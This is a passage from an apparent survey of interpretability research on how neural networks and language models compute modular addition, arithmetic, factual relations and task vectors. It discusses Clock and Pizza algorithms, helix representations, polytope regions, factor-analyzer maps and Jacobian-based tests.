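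A network can also use the circle without multiplying. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm above the Clock and found a second one, the Pizza, in a transformer with constant attention, where the ReLU layer does all the nonlinear work. The Pizza averages the two vectors on the circle:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

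All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The first factor sets a point's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the point on the opposite side. The network has to treat opposite points alike, which it can do with the absolute-value fold that Montúfar and colleagues describe.

The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then the centre, whatever their sum. On a circle of ten digits, 1 and 6 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 7, although their sums are 7 and 9. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle has different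 opposite pairs. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way, and it reached 100% with three circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They describe the input to a first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, as

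cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If the phases φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons at one frequency receive only the sum of the two circle vectors, which has two dimensions. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive all four coordinates. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in these inputs, as they did in a Pizza. Across hundreds of other networks, the distribution of phases was nearly the same with constant attention as with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock does not arise in practice. But their result concerns only the inputs to the neurons, and Zhong and colleagues had also found a difference in how the whole network responds to changes in the two numbers being added. The gradients for the first and second number had a cosine similarity of 99% in the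 constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary-attention network.

Researchers agree that the circle exists, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The paper contrasts it with a general theory of classifiers that predicts 58 dimensions for a modulus of 59, one fewer than the number of answers.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe each neuron by the numbers that switch it on. With a modulus of 66, the response of a neuron at frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For instance, the only digit that is odd and divisible by 5 is 5. A prime modulus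 has no useful cosets, but each neuron is still on only for numbers near the peaks of its wave. McCracken and colleagues call these numbers an approximate coset. If a neuron responds most to a = s and b = t, it most strongly supports answers near s + t.

They tested this description by replacing neurons with fitted waves. In fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers, test accuracy stayed at 100% even when they replaced every neuron. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b. Each neuron in these networks follows a simple rule about where the numbers lie on a circle, so a description of the individual neurons would look like a collection of rules, but together the neurons in a layer perform a single operation, a rotation, on all pairs of numbers.

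An earlier proposal generalised rotation to other tasks by suggesting that networks represent each element of a mathematical group as a matrix and multiply the matrices. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues instead found circuits built on cosets in networks trained to combine permutations. McCracken and colleagues take this as a sign that cosets, exact or approximate, are the common mechanism for all groups, but they have not tested the groups between addition and permutations.

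### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers have proposed three accounts of how they compute the answers. All three are based on studies of models that are small or old by current standards.

The first is a collection of rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures how much the answer changes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they found that a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers matter. These components alone account for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. The heads copy the numbers to the last token, and the MLP layers from the 16th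 onwards write the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, are enough for this.

Important neurons respond to patterns. One, for example, is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one pattern, where a match required a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate the neuron most and those that fit the pattern. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the prompts that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Part of this difference is expected, because neurons were matched to patterns by the prompts that activate them most, and switching off a neuron has little effect on prompts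 where it was barely active.

A simple shortage of rules probably doesn't explain the model's errors. On average, prompts it got wrong fitted more patterns than prompts it got right, but the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the vectors that represent numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B when the models add numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted each number's vector to a helix, using the number itself plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then gave GPT-J a prompt with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted vector for the original number. At the best layer, this raised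 the score of the right answer to the original sum by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 gained by inserting the real vector. Inserting a fit based on the nine directions in which the real vectors vary most raised the score by only 6.13.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model could complete 80% of the prompts with 1% of the neurons, and replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of their performance.

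The weak point is the middle step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The final helix shows only how the model represents the answer, since a lookup table that stored each answer in the model's usual format for numbers would produce the same helix. The a + b helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1, perhaps because that model uses gated neurons. Models that split numbers into single digits must need further steps.

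Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the third account in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a transcoder on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how the model completes "36+59=". The transcoder's features can write to several later layers. Some features represent the last digits and others the approximate sizes of the numbers. Intermediate features respond to combinations, such as one that is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. A second path estimates the sum at around 92, and the two paths together give 95.

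Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by reversing the sign of features in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" left the estimate of the answer's size mostly intact but changed the answer to 98, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. Their features also leave part of the model's computation unexplained. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22% on general text, with an average of 235 features active per token.

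### How far the accounts conflict

The rule and helix accounts both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In both, a few attention heads collect the numbers and later MLP layers do the arithmetic. Their descriptions of the neurons are also largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as a wave of period 2 with a threshold. The helix can also produce a neuron that responds to a range. For sums up to 198, a neuron could respond between roughly 150 and 180 if its input were a wave of period 100 that peaks at 165, plus a slight upward slope that keeps the neuron off around 65. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron includes both a slope and such waves.

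A computation on a helix may therefore look like a bag of heuristics when examined neuron by neuron, as in the small networks. The match is incomplete, because the fitted waves lose about a quarter of the performance. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the helix method, but they also found important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and waves cannot describe those features.

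The accounts differ on how a model gets from two numbers, a and b, to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show that it needs some intermediate step. A unit adds a contribution from a to a contribution from b, then applies a threshold. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit is on for both of the first two sums, it must also be on for at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6. So no single unit can respond to exactly the pairs that add up to 5, but a unit can respond to one pair, and a later unit can combine the outputs of several such units.

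This argument applies to individual units, and a weighted sum of many units can avoid the constraint. In a Pizza network, a neuron with phase φ receives r cos(θ + φ), where θ = w(a + b)/2 and r = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2). Suppose the phases are evenly spread and each neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(2φ + wc). After the ReLU, the contributions of all the neurons then add up to a multiple of

|r| cos(w(a + b − c)).

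Apart from the factor |r|, this is the Clock's score. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Yip and colleagues that describes the MLP layer of a Pizza network as doing numerical integration in this way. The intermediate step can therefore consist of many broad neurons instead of a table of pairs.

### Do the table entries come from the network or the tool?

The penalty on active features in a transcoder's training favours the table, as it favoured the word list in the translation example. In the Pizza calculation, about half of the neurons are on for any pair of numbers, while a table needs only one entry. Lindsey and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, accept that the table is accurate in a sense but argue that it misses structure in the model and is highly inefficient. This was one of their reasons for developing mixtures of linear transforms. Ameisen and colleagues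 likewise say that their features may not be the most efficient way to divide up the computation.

Interventions on the features can't show whether the network adds with a lookup table or a shared mechanism such as rotation. The feature for 6 + 9 is inactive on other pairs of digits, so removing it can't change other sums, even if the network applies one rotation to every pair. Reversing the feature spread the model's answers to 36 + 59 over a range of about five, which confirms that this direction matters for the last digit. A better test would switch off the neurons that contribute most to the feature and check the other sums. If the network uses a table, errors should appear only when the last digits are 6 and 9, whereas a shared mechanism should produce errors on many pairs.

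The available evidence on neurons suggests that different additions share parts. Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons that respond to all even first numbers or to all results from 150 to 180, which cover far more than one pair of digits. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed arithmetic features from Llama 3.1 8B, they also damaged addition as a whole. The division into separate pairs is therefore probably due in large part to the transcoder, although Haiku is a different model and its neurons could be more specific.

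A neuron that covers a whole range of results is a single feature of rank one, and it only narrows down the possible answers. A group of such neurons amounts to a shared transformation if one rule relates their output weights to the inputs they respond to. McCracken and colleagues found such a rule in small networks. A shared transformation is harder to establish in language models, because a correct table of sums obeys the same rule. The training text also probably contains every sum of two two-digit numbers, so researchers can't hold out 70% of the pairs the way Nanda and colleagues did.

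Changing the input does not distinguish the accounts well either. Turning the vector for b by 36 degrees on the circle with period 10 changes its last digit to the next one, and a table would use the next entry. Turning it by 18 degrees gives a vector halfway between two digits. A rotation would place the answer halfway between two neighbouring points, while a table with broad gates would average those points, which gives the same direction and 95% of the length.

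### Reuse in other operations

If a model has a general mechanism for addition, other tasks might use parts of it. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation, while the rest served at least one other. This overlap does not show that the models reuse a general mechanism for addition, because a neuron that detects even numbers, for example, could be useful in all four operations.

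The representation of numbers works better for some tasks than for others. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments on GPT-J, the helix achieved 95% of the effect of the real vector on subtracting 23. On division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it did worse than the same number of directions chosen for their variance alone. Small networks show a similar pattern. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that embeddings learned on modular addition speed up learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but neither helps with multiplication. Subtraction is a turn in the opposite direction on the same circle, so it can use the same arrangement of numbers. Multiplying by 2 doubles each number's angle, which moves different numbers by different amounts.

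## Regions of activation space and what they mean

Researchers know in advance which arithmetic inputs should share an operation, but they don't know this for ordinary text, so some have started by mapping activation space. They look for regions where the inputs have something in common and ask whether each region has a single meaning.

### Grouping linear regions by activation pattern

Black and colleagues found that scaling up the hidden activations of InceptionV1, an image classifier, for a picture of a cougar changed the network's classification to cheetah. If a vector's direction carried its meaning and its length only the strength, multiplying the vector by a constant would not change what it represents. A longer vector pushes some later neurons across their thresholds, so the later layers apply a different matrix to it. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range.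 Feature composition does not specify that range, and Black and colleagues proposed that the boundaries between polytopes might define it.

To find groups of polytopes with similar matrices, they compared activation patterns. Two inputs share the rank-one terms of all the neurons that are on for both. If these terms are of equal size and nearly orthogonal to each other, as they are in a wide layer with random weights, the cosine similarity of the two matrices is about

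n_both / √(n_1 n_2),

where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of neurons that each input switches on, and n_both is the number that they share. Two inputs that each switch on 1,000 neurons and have 900 in common therefore get matrices with a similarity of about 0.9.

The estimate fails when a few neurons have unusually large weights. Suppose two inputs activate the same 900 ordinary neurons, and one also activates another neuron whose term is 30 times as large as each of the others. The patterns differ in only one neuron, but the similarity falls to about 0.7.

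The formula also gives a baseline for unrelated inputs. If every neuron is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others, two unrelated inputs share about half of their active neurons, and their Jacobians have a similarity of about 0.5 before any training. A similarity of 0.5 within a region of such a layer would therefore not be evidence of a learned transformation.

### Clusters, boundaries and scaling

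Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. They looked for such regions by clustering activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of the language model GPT-2 small. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. They then clustered GPT-2's activation patterns, and these clusters also made sense. One in an early layer contained "http" and "https", while later layers had clusters for spans of time, decimal points and terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

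Black and colleagues found the second result mildly surprising, because the patterns discard the size of each activation. But a layer with random weights would give much the same result. The probability that a random neuron without a bias is on for one of two vectors and off for the other is proportional to the angle between them. It is one third at 60 degrees and one half at 90 degrees, so vectors that point in similar directions get similar patterns. If the activations already form meaningful clusters, their patterns will too, even if the layer's weights are random.

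Some directions also kept their meaning throughout a layer. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each activation as a sum of positive amounts of a few directions. When they compared these directions with the clusters of activation patterns, most directions had a single meaning. They infer that the matrices of all the polytopes in that layer must be somewhat similar. This doesn't follow, because a direction could indicate medical text in every polytope while the layer processed it differently in each.

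They also expected more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, because a network needs its nonlinear steps where similar inputs require different outputs. They estimated boundary density by counting the neurons whose state differed between two images and dividing by the distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but highly significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show lower density within classes.

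Dividing by distance may not completely remove its effect. Suppose all vectors have length 1, images of the same class are 60 degrees apart, and images of different classes are 90 degrees apart. Random neurons separate a third of the same-class pairs, which are a distance of 1 apart, and half of the different-class pairs, which are 1.41 apart. The density is then 6% higher between classes, even though no neuron has learned to separate them. The untrained network doesn't rule this out, because it hasn't yet learned to place images of the same class close together.

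Black and colleagues found mixed evidence when they scaled activation vectors. They predicted that the network's answer would change where a vector crosses many boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between a typical activation and the origin, but the answer also changed often when they lengthened the vector, even though boundaries were sparse there. They concluded that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

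The algebra suggests why lengthening a vector crosses few boundaries. When a vector x is scaled by s, a neuron in the next layer receives s(w·x) + b, which changes sign at most once as s grows, so beyond some scale no neuron in that layer switches. Within a polytope, the class scores are sMx + c for a fixed matrix M and vector c. Each score is linear in s, and two scores can cross as s grows. The network's answer can therefore change while its matrix stays the same, so a region with one transformation need not have one meaning.

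### Do polytopes explain anything?

In the online discussion of this work, a reader objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the description is always true. The question is whether it makes a network easier to understand. The reader added that explaining a network through feature composition does not require assuming that the network is linear. On that view, a nonlinear layer turns one set of meaningful directions into another, as in the modular addition networks, and researchers have to work out how.

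The comparisons with untrained networks are a partial answer. Training changed the density of boundaries within classes and produced the dense shell around the origin, which the untrained network lacked. However, the untrained InceptionV1 was a poor control for scaling because its activations converged on the same output for different inputs. This may be due to how that version normalises them, but Black and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Both comparisons are also about where boundaries lie, so they don't show that polytopes are the right unit for describing a computation.

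The reader also pointed out that a transformer rescales each vector to a roughly constant length whenever a layer reads it from the residual stream. The layer therefore receives little information about the vector's original length, so meaning is more likely to depend on direction. Sharkey, one of the polytope researchers, found this reasonable but replied that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. For example, if all the boundaries pass through the origin, every polytope extends outwards without limit and corresponds to a set of directions.

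Black and colleagues write that they are "not sure" whether the benefits of the approach outweigh its drawbacks. One drawback is that clustering assigns each input to a single group, whereas features can combine. Representing ten independent yes-or-no properties takes ten features but 1,024 clusters. Black and colleagues suggest looking for directions among the activation patterns instead, so that several could apply to one input. Sharkey later turned to a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations, and discussed it in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

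### Regions with a centre and local directions

A more recent method also divides activation space into regions but describes the variation within each one. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It represents an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, and the columns of W_k are its local directions. The vector z holds the activation's coordinates along those directions, and ε is noise, independent in each dimension. Both z and ε follow normal distributions, so each region is a cloud of points around its centre, stretched along the local directions. Its covariance is

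C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ,

where the diagonal matrix Ψ contains the noise variances.

The clouds overlap, so the model calculates the probability that an activation belongs to each region:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_i π_i N(x; μ_i, C_i),

where π_k is the overall share of activations in region k and N is the normal density. This probability works like a gate, but it selects a description of the activation, not an operation that the network performs on it. Rotating the columns of W_k within the space they span leaves the model unchanged, so the subspace is meaningful but a single column need not be.

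Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used two layers from each network, about one third and two thirds of the way through. For each layer they trained models with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, all with ten local directions per region. They trained each model on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection. They set the starting centres with k-means, a simple clustering method, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

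Some regions are broad and others narrow. One broad region in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation to its centre promotes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy", while its local directions separate fantasy worlds, television series and detective stories. A narrow region covers the word "National", and its local directions distinguish historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, but Llama's regions remained mostly broad even in the largest models. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label the regions, and three people labelled 29 of them in exactly the same way. Agreement was weaker on whether a local direction reflects meaning or syntax.

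Broad topics often span several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared a theme with all three. A broad concept such as emotion may therefore have no single centre or subspace.

Ten directions capture only part of the variation inside a region. With equal numbers of regions, k-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest centre, had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the factor analyzers. The local directions therefore remove roughly a quarter to a third of the error left by using the centre alone. The largest factor analyzers had lower error than sparse autoencoders at two of the four layers in the paper's figures, although Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders reconstruct activations better in all settings.

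They also measured how much of each reconstruction was interpretable, weighting each part by its length. The average was 96% for factor analyzers and 29% for sparse autoencoders, but the tests differed. For an autoencoder feature, a language model judged whether an existing description fitted the text. For the local part of a factor analyzer, people judged whether the activation shared a theme with its nearest neighbours but not with distant points. Interpreting an autoencoder's reconstruction also requires explaining many separate features, whereas interpreting a factor analyzer's requires explaining only a centre and an offset.

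### Finding and changing concepts

Shafran and colleagues tested whether these regions and directions contain information that the model uses. They used two sets of tasks from a benchmark for localization, or finding the part of an activation that carries a given property. A researcher changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The property is an entity's continent, language or country in the RAVEL tasks, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question in the MCQA task.

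The table gives the accuracies. PCA uses the directions in which activations vary most. DBM and DAS are supervised methods that use the benchmark's labels to learn where the property is represented. The factor analyzers and autoencoders find their components without labels, but a supervised step then selects the useful ones.

| Model | Property | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Factor analyzers | DBM | DAS |
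|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
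| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The factor analyzers beat the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks and DBM on five. They beat DAS only on continents, by a small margin. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained new models with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own data and reported the best of several settings, which may have improved the results.

It is less clear that the division into regions caused the improvement. On the RAVEL tasks, a single factor analyzer for the whole space scored as well as the mixture. In Gemma, the centres alone did about as well as the full model, so either a few global directions or a rough location is enough to identify a continent. On answer position, the single analyzer fell to about 35% in both models, and using only the centres reduced Gemma's score from 80% to 39%. The researchers conclude that answer position requires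 local variation. But PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3%, so the single analyzer may have failed because it had too few directions, not because it lacked regions.

For steering, which changes what a model writes by editing its activations, they moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k.

The model then continued the phrase "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. Each concept's score came from the best of 15 steering strengths. In Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at the earlier of the two layers. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores. Simple prompting and a supervised steering method, ReFT-r1, outperformed all the unsupervised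 methods.

Moving towards a centre replaces part of the original activation with an average activation for a topic, and at α = 1 it replaces all of it. The result confirms that later layers respond to the activation's location, but it would be the same whether those layers applied one matrix to the whole region or used many separate features. The concepts also differed between methods, because the researchers sampled centres and autoencoder features at random. Broad topics may be easier to steer towards than specific ones.

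### The missing comparison of Jacobians

These maps don't show how a layer transforms its inputs, as the hypothetical translation layer illustrates. Its 50 English words vary in ten dimensions, so a factor analyzer with ten local directions could describe them with one centre and one subspace. That description would be equally accurate whether the layer used a word list or a single matrix, because it depends only on the inputs. Conversely, one matrix can be used in several distant regions, as in the folding network.

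The arrangement of regions also changes from layer to layer. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that a text's neighbours in activation space change with depth within a model, but are largely the same at corresponding depths in independently trained models. Different mechanisms could produce the same groups, so this similarity doesn't show how a layer forms them.

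To find out whether a region has a shared transformation, researchers would need to compare a layer's Jacobians at many activations within the region. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of an MLP layer, including the normalisation before it but excluding the residual connection. The product J(x)W_k gives the effect of a small move along each of the region's local directions. If the transformation were shared, this product would be nearly constant across the region. The test requires only ten directional derivatives per activation, so it is feasible for large models.

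The baselines would again be equally distant activations from different regions and a layer with random weights. Because the ten directions miss most of the variation around the centre, a second test should use whole activations. Researchers could average the Jacobians and outputs over some activations in the region, then predict the output for the others:

f(x) ≈ f̄_k + J̄_k (x − μ_k).

Accurate predictions across the whole region would be evidence that the network applies one shared matrix there. Researchers would then have to edit the neurons that contribute to J̄_k to find out whether a single mechanism produces it.

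No published study seems to have made this comparison for regions of a language model. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* calculates Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Shafran and colleagues mapped, but only for one input at a time. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a method by Gurnee and colleagues that averages the Jacobian between two layers over a collection of texts. In the middle layers of a standard transformer, this average gives interpretable readings and supports effective edits. This suggests that the individual Jacobians have something in common, but some agreement is guaranteed because layers only add to the residual stream. An average over all texts also can't show whether Jacobians agree more closely within a region than between regions.

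The closest measurement comes from Sattelberg and colleagues, who clustered the linear functions that digit classifiers apply to 60,000 training images, one function per image. For each test image, they replaced the network's own function with the average function of the nearest cluster. Ten clusters were enough for Inception-v3 to exceed 96% accuracy, while two small convolutional networks needed 10,000. ResNet-152 performed poorly with every number of clusters they tried, although its original accuracy of 98.9% was almost the same as Inception's 99.1%. Two networks can therefore solve the same task almost equally well but differ greatly in how much their linear functions have in common. Because the clustering grouped functions rather than inputs, it doesn't show whether images close together in activation space share a function.

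## Whether one operation serves many inputs in language models

In other experiments on language models, researchers group inputs by task instead of by region of activation space. They estimate an operation from some of a task's inputs and test it on the rest.

### One linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. They tried to replace most of the model's computation with one affine map, meaning a matrix plus a fixed vector. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer. The procedure has four steps:

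1. Choose eight subjects, and write a prompt for each one that includes the other seven as worked examples.
2. For each subject s_i, compute the Jacobian J_i of F at that point.
3. Average the results: W = mean(J_i) and b = mean(F(s_i) − J_i s_i).
4. For a new subject, predict F(s) ≈ βWs + b and take the word with the highest score.

W underestimates how much the output changes, and the constant β corrects for this. For GPT-J, the study's main model, β was 2.25. The procedure resembles the proposed Jacobian test for regions of activation space, but its inputs are subjects of one relation, and its map covers attention and MLP layers together.

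Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, and counted only the facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It failed most clearly when the answers were names of people or companies. GPT-J named the correct chief executive for 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers.

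Simpler maps were less accurate. One added the same vector to every subject, which is the kind of common shift the parallelism score measures. Its lower accuracy suggests these relations need a matrix. A regression on eight subjects also did worse, probably because eight pairs determine a matrix in at most eight directions, whereas each Jacobian covers every direction.

They also tested whether the model's answers depend on the directions that W uses. To change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, they took the final activation o′ of a guitarist and added

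Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

to the subject's activation, where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The edit counted as a success if "guitar" became the model's top answer. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers. This shows that later layers respond to the directions in W. But, as with edits to the numbers in a sum, a model with a separate entry for each musician could respond in the same way.

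### Does the map find the answer or only read it out?

No rule derives "Rome" from "Italy", so a model has to store each capital somewhere. A single matrix can still fit the relation if earlier layers have added the capital to the country's activation. Hernandez and colleagues found evidence for this. When they applied their method to the subject's initial embedding, before the early layers had processed it, the resulting maps matched the model much less often.

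*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) repeated the original experiment on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The map for capital cities matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries, while the map for people's fathers matched it for only 7.5% of people. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored.

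They then asked whether they could predict such differences without naming the relation. They used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and computed

mean(J_i (s − s_i)),

where the s_i are other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. This shows which words the model associates with one country more than with the others. For each relation, they recorded how highly this list ranked the model's actual answers. Across 28 relations, the ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the relation's own linear map. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject.

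The model's free text also suggests that a relation is easier to read out linearly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. When Rohweder and colleagues asked for facts about a city, the model mentioned its country 96% of the time, but it mentioned a person's father only 11% of the time. If so, the model links Italy to Rome earlier, possibly through separate features, and the shared map only retrieves the result.

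The number of possible answers also matters. The map for the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, did better than the ranking predicted. The maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer, did worse than predicted. Some scores are too high because the test checks only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University", so a map can pass without identifying the university.

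Some of the failures may be due to the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps to larger sets of facts and found linear structure where the original method, which used few examples, had not. The best layers averaged a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for companies, where 1 means that the map always ranks the right answer first. But a map fitted to many correct answers can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so these results need the same kind of editing test. Grammar is an easier case, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear maps are highly effective for relations between word forms.

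### Maps shared between relations

A map for one relation sometimes works for another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025). The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a character trait were nearly interchangeable, with accuracies of around 65%. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties, such as a gender or a country, rather than specific relations. The gender results alone are weak evidence, because there are so few possible answers that a map could do fairly well while ignoring the subject.

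Christ and colleagues also compressed all 47 maps into one small model. Apart from constant terms, it builds the matrix for relation R as

W_R = P_out (a_1 T_1 + a_2 T_2 + …) P_in.

P_in reduces the 4,096 numbers representing the subject to a few dozen, and P_out expands the result again. Every relation uses the same core matrices T_k, but the weights a_k depend on the relation. With 50 dimensions on each side and 30 core matrices, the model has about 607,000 numbers, whereas 47 separate matrices would have 788 million. Compressed models with fewer than a million numbers were more accurate than maps estimated from Jacobians, which averaged 41% accuracy. The comparison favours the compressed models because the researchers trained them directly on the correct answers.

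A stricter test is whether the compressed model can produce a map for a relation it was not trained on. On general relations, it succeeded only when the new relation was so close to a known one that their maps were interchangeable. On arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", its maps for new relations were 96% accurate on average. This fits the rotation account of addition, in which the matrices for all numbers are mixtures of the same two matrices. General relations may not share a structure like this, or 79 relations may be too few to reveal it.

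### Vectors that trigger a task

In the experiments on relations, the prompt specifies the relation, but a model can also infer a task from examples, such as a list of words with their opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task in such prompts. They extracted this representation as a function vector and inserted it into other contexts, including ordinary text and prompts without examples, where the model then performed the task. The effects were strongest in the middle layers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that these vectors are robust to changes in the prompt's wording.

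The function vector can trigger the same task for many words, but this doesn't show that the model treats all of them in the same way. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each pair of opposites. The neuron that promotes "big" receives 1 if the word is "small" and another 1 if the function vector is present, and it switches on only if the total exceeds 1.5, so it needs both. One vector can enable thousands of such neurons, even though each stores a separate pair of words.

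The trigger could also work more simply. If the later layers were linear, adding a vector would change the scores of all possible answers by the same amounts whatever the subject. A vector for "capital of" could raise the scores of all capitals, and the subject's own associations would then determine which capital scored highest. Rohweder and colleagues similarly write their linear maps as an average output for the relation plus a term that depends on the subject. However, Todd and colleagues report that information about the set of possible answers is not enough to reconstruct a function vector, so this account is at best incomplete. They also found that adding two vectors triggers, to some extent, a combination of their tasks.

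The test proposed for addition would also work here. Researchers could switch off the neurons that respond when both the vector and "small" are present, then check whether the model can still produce the opposites of other words.

### Operations shared between languages

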